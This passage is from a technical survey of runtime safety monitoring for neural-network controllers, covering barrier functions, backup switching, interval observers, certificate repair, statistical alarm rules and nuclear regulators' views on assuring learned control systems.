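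| Distance to obstacle | B | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 10 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 100 metres the limit is more than most cars can manage, so it has no effect. At 60 metres the car may hold its speed, and at 50 it must brake at half force or harder.

With such a function, the system can *filter* the network's command instead of switching controllers, changing the command only as much as the condition requires. If the network outputs −1 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter sends −2.5 m/s² to the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters interfere less than switching and can enforce several limits at once, while switching usually covers one or a few. But a filter needs access to the low-level commands. For example, a filter that can change only a spacecraft's next target direction has little direct control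 over how fast the spacecraft turns.

### Interval observers

These rules assume exact measurements of distance and speed. With noisy sensors, the monitor can use an *interval observer*, which calculates a lower and an upper bound on each quantity, and apply its rule to the worst combination, the shortest distance and the highest speed. Suppose the distance is between 44 and 48 metres and the speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. The midpoints, 46 metres and 20 m/s, would just pass the switching rule. But at 20.5 m/s the car needs 47.8 metres and may have only 44, so the backup takes over.

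An interval observer runs two copies of the plant's equations, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper, and corrects both with each new sensor reading. If the equations include a network, the observer also has to bound the network's output. It does this by carrying ranges from layer to layer, as Cheng's robust activation monitor does.

In *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, Lan (2023) simulated a car whose cruise control was a small network. The observer predicted the gap to the car ahead 0.05 seconds in advance, and the car braked whenever the lower bound fell to 5 metres. With these alerts, the car braked three times and avoided the collision that occurred without them.

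The observer could also detect faulty data from the car ahead by checking whether a reading fell outside the predicted range. It detected position errors as small as 5 centimetres and speed errors of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s, but missed a speed error of 0.09 m/s. It missed all three acceleration errors, including one of 3 m/s², because its predicted range covered every acceleration the car was physically capable of. The simulated position sensor was accurate to a millimetre, and a less accurate one would widen the ranges.

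An alarm from an interval observer is ambiguous because the plant may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, point out that correct bounds can become too wide to be useful, so their design also limits the width. Their observer needs the plant model, the network's weights, and known limits on the initial state and the inputs.

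### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working Simplex systems. In each, software divides one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one part, and the monitor and backup controller run in the other, so a crash or an intruder on the network's side should not affect the monitor or the backup.

The first system balances a pole on a motor-driven arm. Its state x has four numbers: the angles of the arm and the pole, and their speeds. The backup is a simple formula that multiplies the errors in these numbers by fixed amounts. To find its recoverable set, Nesti and colleagues fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside the region from which the backup brings the pole upright. The network may stay in control while

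xᵀPx < 1

where the matrix P describes the ellipsoid. After a switch, the network resumes only when this value falls below 0.1.

In a simplified version with only the pole, the value might be (angle/10)² + (speed/50)², in degrees and degrees per second. An angle of 8 degrees and a speed of 40 degrees per second would each be within separate limits of 10 and 50, but together they give 1.28, so the backup takes over. The backup keeps control until the pole is almost still, for example at 2 degrees and 10 degrees per second, which gives 0.08.

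Nesti and colleagues checked the ellipsoid by simulating the backup controller from many points on its boundary, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%. The backup recovered every time, although sampling can't prove that it always will. Strictly, the monitor should also test the predicted next state, since one bad command might carry the pole out of the recoverable set before the next check. They left this test out to save computing time, and the omission caused no trouble in their experiments.

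When someone pushed the real pole hard, the monitor switched to the backup. The backup steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. The push might have been too strong, so the switch does not prove that the network was faulty. The monitor also checks for late commands. The slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control period.

The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units receives three distances from a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) and outputs a speed and a rate of turn. Nesti and colleagues defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than writing equations for everything that could go wrong. The first zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s and the second to 1 m/s. In the third, the rover stops, and a person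 has to approve a restart.

They tested the zones in several ways:

- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s and aimed it at a wall. The zones slowed the rover, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR period, a tenth of a second.
- They imitated a cyber-attack by doubling the network's output, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the first two zones limited its speed several times. It finished the course without an emergency stop.

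These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they are individual runs, so they do not give a collision rate. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller than the front ones because wider zones would have caused many false stops in such a narrow corridor. Both networks are small, and neither steers from camera images. The rover uses its camera only to detect a code that marks the end of the course.

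### Checking a learned barrier in operation

For many plants, nobody can write down a good barrier function. Engineers can instead train a second network, called a *neural certificate*, to act as one. Like any trained network, it may be wrong for some states, so a program has to verify that it meets the three conditions.

Checking every state in advance soon becomes impractical. If a program needs 100 grid points for each quantity, a plant with six quantities needs 100⁶, or a trillion. A single path through the same space needs only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, and only near the states that the plant is about to reach:

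1. The monitor calculates the reachable set for the next few seconds from the plant model and the limits on the commands.
2. If this set contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more until the next step.
3. If it does, the monitor searches between the present state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero, the certificate's boundary.
4. It checks the barrier conditions around that point and then in neighbouring regions. If one fails, it raises an alarm and a backup can take over.

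The fourth step is fast because the certificate is a network of ReLUs. The network is linear across all states that produce the same on-off pattern in its units, so the program can check those states together.

Henzinger and colleagues simulated one satellite approaching another, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. They tried certificates of four sizes and compared verification in advance with alarms during 323 runs:

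| Certificate | Verification in advance | Runs with an alarm, looking 4 s ahead | Looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds available. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so the slowest check matters more than the average. Checks take longest near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor has the most regions to examine.

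An alarm means that the certificate fails in some state the satellite could reach, but the satellite may still stay safe. Looking further ahead gives a backup controller more time to act, but it also means checking more states that the satellite will never visit. Some of the 181 alarms may therefore have been unnecessary. Statistical methods can instead estimate how often a learned barrier fails, though this is a weaker guarantee.

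### Repairing a certificate after a change

A certificate can also become invalid because the surroundings change. If a rock falls onto a mine road, the old certificate still treats that spot as safe. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle. Inside the box, their program tries up to three repairs:

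1. It keeps the controller and recalculates only the last layer of weights in the certificate.
2. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well.
3. If that also fails, it retrains both for the box alone.

The program checks the barrier conditions on a grid, with a margin that covers the states between grid points. If no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point and the tested value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.02 is enough. The program then verifies that the plant stays safe when it crosses between the old region and the box.

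Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated systems. These are the total times for the first three new obstacles:

| System | First obstacle | Second | Third | Full retraining for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s | Failed within 2 hours |

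Later repairs are usually faster because the program can reuse the previous repair. Full retraining did not succeed within two hours for any of the later obstacles. In the three cases where full retraining did succeed, local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, but the speedup ranged from about 3 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the systems' performance scores had fallen by 16.2% on average.

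The size of the box affects whether repair succeeds and how long it takes. In the mountain car tests, the program repaired a box of the standard size in 12 seconds. Repair failed when the box was 40% smaller, and it required 403 seconds of local retraining when the box was 40% larger.

*Shielding*, the alternative to repair, checks every command and overrides the unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, shielding took 573 seconds of computing in total and succeeded in 97% of runs, while repair took 96 seconds and succeeded in all of them. Repair is worthwhile when a vehicle passes the same obstacle repeatedly.

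Repair is too slow to avoid an obstacle directly ahead. A car at 20 m/s travels more than 200 metres during the fastest repair in the table, so a backup controller has to stop the car first. The method also assumes that the vehicle's sensors have already detected the obstacle.

### In the air and in orbit

The US Air Force has used this kind of protection for learned controllers on a piloted aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, recalled that after such a disconnection, "things still look like they're going bad initially", but then slowly improve.

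Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety system stayed the same, so the engineers did not have to reassess it each time they changed the controller. In mock dogfights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* describes later flights in which the AI locked onto its targets, a task that human operators had done in 2024.

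The X-62A is an unusually favourable case. Engineers know well how an F-16 flies, and its backup includes an experienced pilot.

Satellites have an easier safe state, because many can drift for a while without harm. On 30 October 2025, a learned controller turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite, to a commanded direction, and the satellite settled to within 1 degree in 114 seconds. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. A "Safety Cage" switches the network off and leaves the satellite idle if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. Other limits restrict the speed and torque of the spinning wheels that turn it.

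The team had tightened these limits after the original training. The network had never been trained to stay within the rotation limit, so it might have exceeded that limit on large turns and triggered a shutdown. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it further with the limits in place. If engineers develop a network and its monitor separately, the two can interrupt the mission even when each works as designed.

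Hobbs and colleagues tested another learned controller on a small satellite. The network pointed a sensor, keeping it within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A separate monitor, BetterNet, used the network's activations to predict whether it would meet both requirements. The prediction began to worsen about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite missed its pointing requirement nearly six minutes later, at about 1,250 seconds. But the network had correctly turned away from the target to avoid the Sun. Switching to a backup on BetterNet's warning would have interrupted a controller that was keeping the sensor safe. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of their switching and filtering safeguards to later work.

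### What the approach depends on

The monitor needs an accurate plant model to switch in time. The switching distance of 45.7 metres is based on braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car would need 73.4 metres. If the monitor still switched at 45.7 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or 46 kilometres an hour. Engineers can always assume a wet road, but the backup will then interrupt many safe drives on dry roads.

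The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the plant's state. If the distance sensor overestimates the gap by 5 metres on the dry road, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The backup also has to work when it takes over, and a verified braking formula doesn't help if the brakes have failed. Engineers therefore still need the ordinary diagnostic tests for sensors and actuators. Stopping is a simple backup for a rover, but some tasks, such as landing an aircraft in fog, have no simple backup.

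The methods with the strongest guarantees handle few quantities: four for the pendulum and six for the satellite rendezvous. A robot arm clearing a table must account for the position, shape and grip of every object, and nobody has equations that cover all of these. Engineers can instead set simple limits, such as a maximum speed near people, but a robot can stay within them and still drop a glass.

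The approach is weakest when the network is also the sensor. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images as 100 metres when the true distance is 40. The barrier function then allows the car to accelerate, and the backup, if it uses the same estimate, does not brake either. An interval observer helps only if someone can bound the network's error. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later components use. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. To do that, a component has to detect that its own output is unreliable, a problem that monitors of inputs and activations have only partly solved.

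Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the rover's monitor and backup controller only data from LiDAR, which measures distance directly. That works for an obstacle in a corridor, but distance measurements would not be enough for a landing aircraft to distinguish a runway from a motorway.

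## Turning monitor scores into alarms

When a neural network is the only component that can recognise the runway, engineers depend on monitors that score its inputs, activations or outputs. Even a monitor that almost always scores failing cases higher than sound ones can produce unusable alarms.

### Rare failures and frequent checks

A monitor that checks a sound controller ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them result in a false alarm, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour. The OpenVLA probe that gave about three warnings per attempt had this problem.

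Judging whole runs instead of single checks leaves a second problem, which is that failures may be rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of failing runs and 5% of sound ones. In 1,000 runs there will be on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 1.9% of the alarms are right. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

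P(failure | alarm) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of runs that fail, s is the share of failing runs with an alarm, and f is the share of sound runs with an alarm.

This monitor ranks runs very well. If its scores follow two bell curves with the same spread, one for sound runs and one for failing runs, its AUROC is 0.99. Raising the threshold makes each alarm more believable, but the monitor then misses more failures:

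| Sound runs with an alarm | Failures caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 37% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 50% |

Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58–71% of their monitor's alarms are correct, depending on the threshold. But this figure applies only where failures are as common as in the test. For example, if half the runs in a test fail and 71% of the alarms are correct, only about 0.2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct where 1 run in 1,000 fails.

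A high AUROC can also come from the design of the test. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms whose failed runs all lasted until the time limit. A score that only counted elapsed steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, because the failed runs were the longest. It would be useless as a warning, since at any given step it is the same for every run still in progress.

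### Waiting for several alarms in a row

The simplest remedy is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several suspicious checks in a row. If the checks are independent, this greatly reduces false alarms. At ten checks per second and a 0.1% false-alarm rate per check, two false alarms in a row happen about once in 28 hours, and three in a row about once in three years.

False alarms in neighbouring camera frames are correlated, because glare that triggers one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 3.6 bursts, averaging ten alarms each. Requiring three alarms in a row removes only the shortest bursts and leaves 2.9 an hour. To get down to one false alarm in 28 hours, the rule would have to require about 45 in a row, or 4.5 seconds of continuous alarms,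 during which a car at 20 m/s travels 90 metres.

Averaging scores over a window also delays alarms. *MOON* (2026) tests agents that navigate by following written directions. Partly because its monitor averages scores, the median alarm came 13 steps after the agent left the correct path on one benchmark and 21 steps after on another.

### Cumulative sums

A persistence rule ignores how suspicious each check was. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, uses that information. For each new score x, it calculates how much more likely x would be if the controller had failed than if it were sound, and updates a running value M:

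M = (p₁(x) / p₀(x)) × max(previous M, 1)

Here p₀ is the distribution of scores from a sound controller, and p₁ is the distribution from a failed one. Taking the maximum keeps M from falling so low during a long period of sound operation that a later alarm is delayed.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for a sound controller and on 1 for a failed one. Each score x adds x − 0.5 to a running total, which is the logarithm of how much likelier that score is from a failed controller than from a sound one. If the total is negative, it resets to zero before the next score is added. Scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.1 give totals of −0.3, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4 and 3.0. None of these scores is remarkable alone, since a sound controller exceeds even the highest, 1.6, in about 5% of checks.

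With a threshold of 13.8 on the running total of scores, the average time to a false alarm is at least a million checks, or about 28 hours at ten checks a second. After a failure, the total rises by about 0.5 per check, so the alarm comes after about 2.8 seconds. A threshold on single scores with the same false-alarm rate would take about 19 minutes on average to detect the failure.

This speed depends on knowing p₁. If the failure moves the average score to 0.4 instead, the total falls by an average of 0.1 per check and keeps returning to zero. If the failure lowers the scores, the test is even less likely to detect it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm frequency when both distributions are known, but that the distribution after the change is usually unknown. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching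 Uncertainty* (2026), for example, applies cumulative sums to robot policies and estimates the normal mean and spread from 50 successful runs. Those runs contain no information about how the scores will behave in a failure nobody has seen.

The test can estimate the change from the incoming data, but its memory use and computing time then grow with the length of the record. Shin and colleagues developed tests that need only a broad description of the data before and after the change. They tried one on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that the points difference in a game never exceeds 80. They defined poor form as an average difference of −1 or lower and improvement as an average above +1. They set the average time to a false alarm to at least 1,000 games, and the test detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The limit on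 false alarms holds even if successive games are not independent. For a controller, an engineer would still have to state which average scores are normal.

A guarantee on the average time between false alarms also allows some of them to come very early. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, distinguish this guarantee from a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Their tests can be set up for either one, and they do not require the engineer to specify in advance which distributions belong before the change and which after.

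### Calibrating on successful runs

*Conformal calibration* uses only scores from successful runs, so it needs no model of failure and doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for each task and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a new successful run resembles the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The method uses only the highest score from each run, so dependence between neighbouring checks doesn't affect this limit.

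By the same argument, an engineer needs 999 successful runs to keep false alarms to at most 1 run in 1,000. Agia calibrated the chair-pushing robot's monitor on ten, which is too few for a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have recorded. Some sets give a threshold that is too low, so the true false-alarm rate will be above 5% for about 38% of sets and above 10% for about 14%. This may explain why a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on familiar tasks.

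On unfamiliar tasks, it met the target in at most 21%. The guarantee no longer applies there, because the new runs do not resemble the calibration runs. Other researchers found the same weakness:

- Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor modelled on SAFE to give 5% false alarms. On tasks it had not been trained on, it gave 26.5%.
- The navigation monitor in *MOON* had nominal rates of 10% and 7.5%. In new buildings, the actual rates were 13.0% and 8.0%.

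Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter method that limits false alarms and missed early warnings together, with 90% confidence. If the calibration data cannot support both limits, the method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the target. In the rest, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of tests. This observed rate is much better than the standard method's, but it is not guaranteed.

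### Evidence that accumulates

An *evidence process* is a number E that starts at 1 and changes with each observation. As long as a stated hypothesis is true, such as "the controller is sound", E is never negative and is not expected to grow. *Ville's inequality* then limits how often it can become large:

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, plays only fair games and stops on reaching 20 dollars. Such gamblers end with at most 1 dollar on average, so at most 1 in 20 can reach 20 dollars. Because this limit covers all steps together, an engineer can check E after every step and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

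Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, applied this in October 2026 to learned barrier functions. In their version, B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If this is true, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. The monitor bets against the claim by multiplying E at each step by

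1 + λ(new B − old B)

The program sets the bet λ before the new value of B arrives. Suppose B is 0.10 and λ is 5. If B rises to 0.13, E grows by 15%. If B then falls to 0.11 and λ is still 5, E shrinks by 10%. The program sets λ higher when recent values have been rising steadily and sets it to zero when they have been falling. It never sets λ above 1/B, so E cannot become negative.

This requires no calibration runs, no model of the failed state and no independence between steps. But it can be slow, because when B rises steadily, the cap on the bets keeps E from growing faster than B. If B starts at 0.1, E cannot reach 10 before B reaches 1, the value that marks the unsafe region.

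Cao and colleagues simulated two systems with valid barriers, with a million runs of each and a false-alarm limit of 5%. From the worst starting point, 0.9% of runs raised an alarm. They then tested two invalid barriers, one that had been valid until they added a disturbance to the system and one that had been badly trained. Alarm rates exceeded 5% from 82% of starting points with the disturbance and from 79% with the badly trained barrier.

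As with the satellite's certificate, an alarm did not mean that the plant was about to become unsafe. With the disturbance, alarms occurred in nearly half of the runs, although none of the runs left the safe set.

The last test used π0.5 on three simulated tasks with a robot arm. Cao and colleagues rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. An alarm locked the joints. They tried three thresholds for E, all of which end at 10 after 300 steps:

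| Threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 46% |
| Starts at about 3.7 and rises | 27% | 76% | 11% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| Starts at about 550 and falls | 10% | 35% | 36% |

The lowest threshold prevented the most exits, but its limit on the false-alarm rate is 27%, not the nominal 10%. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, which is encouraging, but 30 runs cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. Twelve faulty runs would have completed the task, but stopping the arm prevented two of them from doing so.

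Most of the remaining exits were too fast for the monitor. In some runs the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. The barrier used 134 exact quantities from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors, perhaps with another neural network.

Finally, the guarantee applies to each run separately. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, 1,000 sound runs could produce 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5%, the threshold has to rise from 20 to 20,000. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, it takes about 3.3 times as long to reach 20,000 as to reach 20.

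### The latest useful alarm

All these rules gain reliability by waiting for more evidence, and the fallback determines how long they can wait. If the failure would happen at time t_F and the fallback needs a time R to prevent it, the alarm has to come by

t_F − R

If the alarm rule needs time D to collect evidence, the first sign of trouble has to appear by t_F − R − D.

The car in the braking example, moving at 20 m/s, had to start braking 45.7 metres from the obstacle. It covers that distance in 2.3 seconds, so R is 2.3 seconds. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the car would hit it in 5 seconds, so the alarm must come within 2.7 seconds to be useful. With the 45-check persistence rule, the first suspicious check would have to come when the obstacle was about 136 metres away. If a person has to take over, R also includes the time that person needs to notice the alarm, understand the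 situation and act.

In the robot-arm tests by Cao and colleagues, the median alarm came about 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, before the arm would have left the box. That is enough time to lock the joints but hardly enough for a supervisor to intervene.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured R by experiment for a robot handling objects, because nobody can calculate it from a braking formula in that setting. They saved the complete state of the simulation every few steps and ran the robot forward several times from each saved state. They called a state recoverable if they estimated that at least half of such attempts would succeed.

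Of 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, only 14 contained a state from which the robot could recover by simply continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre in which it released the object, backed away and tried again. In those 34 runs, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that counted the time since the arm last made progress caught 88% of the failures, but its average alarm came at step 133.

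The same manoeuvre made recovery less likely in some other tests, so having a fallback does not always help. There was also not always a single point of no return, because 8 of the 20 failures examined more closely went from recoverable to unrecoverable and back again when the manoeuvre was used.

Researchers can also train monitors to give earlier alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues excluded everything after the failure from the training data, so that their monitor would learn what precedes a dropped object rather than what one looks like. They scored monitors by their average detection rate across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, counting a detection only if it came no later than the failure. On simulated tasks that required a new skill, their monitor scored 39%, compared with 30% for a version of SAFE. On new tasks with a real robot, their monitor scored 26% and the version of SAFE scored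 25%. Raising an alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20%, so neither monitor gave much early warning on the real-robot tasks.

### What a false alarm costs

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. When 1.9% of alarms are correct, there are about 53 false alarms for each correct one. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a correct alarm prevents more than 53 times as much harm as a false one causes. This may well be true of a factory press, where an unnecessary stop wastes a minute and a failure may sever someone's hand.

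Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weighed the benefit of alarms against the harm of false ones for robot arms that respond to an alarm by stopping, resetting and starting again. They measured both in units where one reset counts as 1 and a typical successful run as 0.1. For the monitor that measured time since progress, stopping a failing run early saved about 0.09 units. A false alarm lost about 1.24 units, because it wasted a run that would have succeeded and might be followed by further failures. Given that 13.7% of runs failed, the monitor would have broken even with false alarms in 1.01% of successful runs. It raised them in 7.25%, so ignoring it would have been better.

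The false-alarm limit was only 2.0–3.3% in the main tests, even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test conditions, five common measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but no combination clearly reduced costs compared with never intervening.

These failures were harmless because the robot only ran out of time. If a failure could break the robot or injure someone, stopping it early would be worth far more, and more false alarms would be acceptable. Responding with the scripted manoeuvre, which is gentler than a full reset, also cut the monitors' overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not make any of them clearly worthwhile in the main tests.

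An intervention can also turn a success into a failure. In *MOON*, the response to an alarm rescued 43.7% of failing runs on one benchmark but made 44.7% of otherwise successful ones fail. It still helped overall, because about 71% of the alarms were in runs that would have failed. If 1 run in 1,000 failed and 1.9% of alarms were in such runs, the same response would rescue 0.4 runs in 1,000 and make 22 fail.

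The calculation is different again for a plant that has no safe way to stop. Suppose a learned controller would crash an aircraft once in a million landings, and a sudden handover close to the ground causes a crash once in 10,000 handovers. If a monitor catches 95% of the failures and the backup always succeeds in those cases, the monitor prevents 0.95 crashes per million landings. But if it also raises false alarms in 5% of landings, the 50,000 unnecessary handovers cause five crashes. The monitor makes the aircraft safer only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.95%.

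Engineers can reduce this risk by making the first response less drastic. A moderately high score might only trigger a comparison with another sensor or limit how quickly the network's commands can change, while a handover would require stronger evidence. The handover threshold can also be lower at 3,000 feet than at 100 feet, because the aircraft has time to recover from an unnecessary handover.

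### Operators and frequent false alarms

False alarms can do harm even when an alarm only warns a person. An operator who has seen 53 false alarms for each real one has good reason to expect the next to be false too. If the operator acts on only one alarm in ten, regardless of whether it is real, a monitor that detects 95% of failures prevents at most 9.5% of them.

Organisations also switch off alarms that sound too often. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill while approaching Guam. The airport had a radar system to warn air traffic controllers of aircraft flying too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had blocked its warnings across most of the area to reduce false alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board listed this as a contributing factor in the accident.

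## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

A company that wants to use a learned controller in a nuclear plant has to convince a regulator that the plant will be safe. For most components, it can do this with failure rates, test results and design documents. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) explained why such evidence will not be enough for a neural network.

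### The three regulators' advice

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They add that most AI systems are so complex that it is "impossible to gain any significant assurance" of their safety from testing alone. Confidence may therefore have to come from the architecture, meaning the equipment around the AI component and how the two are connected.

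One way to achieve this is to have conventional equipment limit the component's outputs. Suppose a limiter keeps the tank's inflow within 0.04 cubic metres a minute of its normal 0.50. If the outflow is normal, the worst command moves the level by 2 centimetres a minute, so a float switch has ten minutes to act before the level is 20 centimetres off, and nobody needs to know why the network gave the command. But if the drain valve jams open and the tank needs an extra 4 cubic metres a minute, the limiter also blocks the network's correct response.

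The regulators also recommend several independent layers of protection, using the simplest adequate technology because engineers can analyse its failures. They expect AI to be very hard to justify where no conventional system could prevent the consequences of an AI failure. They are more open to it where failure would do little harm and the benefit is clear, as with a robot that spares workers a radiation dose.

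How much scrutiny a system needs depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone can check the output before it takes effect. Engineers have time to check an AI-assisted design for a safety system, but much less time to check the commands of an AI-optimised control algorithm. Either the algorithm must therefore work, or a more robust system must limit the damage if it fails.

Even an AI system with no safety role can create a hazard. The regulators give the example of a system that analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems.

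CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want operators to monitor both the AI system and the plant, and to plan how a person will take over from the AI and when the AI may resume control. They warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works, and so no longer be an effective backup. The regulators describe their advice as neither requirements nor guidance, and each may reject a use of AI that another has accepted.

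### How much credit a monitor can earn

ONR commissioned the consultancy Adelard to study the problem further. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes three kinds of monitor, each with a weakness that limits its value as evidence:

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the operational design domain | Conditions such as suitable lighting are hard to express as a rule |
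| Health | The network's internal values or stated confidence | It usually depends on the network it is meant to check |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within safe limits | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It also warns against treating a network's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A company therefore could not submit a probe score of 0.95 as proof that the controller has a 95% chance of failing, or a score of 0.05 as proof that it is safe.

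Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than monitoring the input. If a network needs good light, the company can install lamps and a light meter instead of judging the lighting from the image.

Keeping a network's outputs within safe limits does not fully justify using it. Adelard points out that a random number generator could stay within the same limits. British operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", so they also have to show that the network is preferable to a conventional alternative.

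Regulators prefer simple backups, but Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional system could take over the AI's task, because the company would probably have used that system in the first place. Adelard therefore expects most handovers to go to a person. But a backup that only has to reach a safe state, as in the Simplex architecture, can be much simpler than the controller it replaces.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) describes engineers in the chemical industry who trained a network to control a tank's level because they could not use a conventional controller. Bye reports that the network worked perfectly once trained. For a similar controller in a nuclear plant, Bye suggests limiting it to a few inputs and outputs, testing it for that use, and relying on backup safety systems if it fails. The safety claim can then rest on the conventional systems.

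Confinement makes testing more informative. If each of the tank network's two inputs can take 1,000 values, a computer can try all million combinations and check that none raises the inflow when the tank is too full. Testing every possible input is impossible for camera images. Bye also asks how engineers would prove that a system is confined, since hidden links could let one cause disable both the controller and its backup.

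### Trying out the arguments

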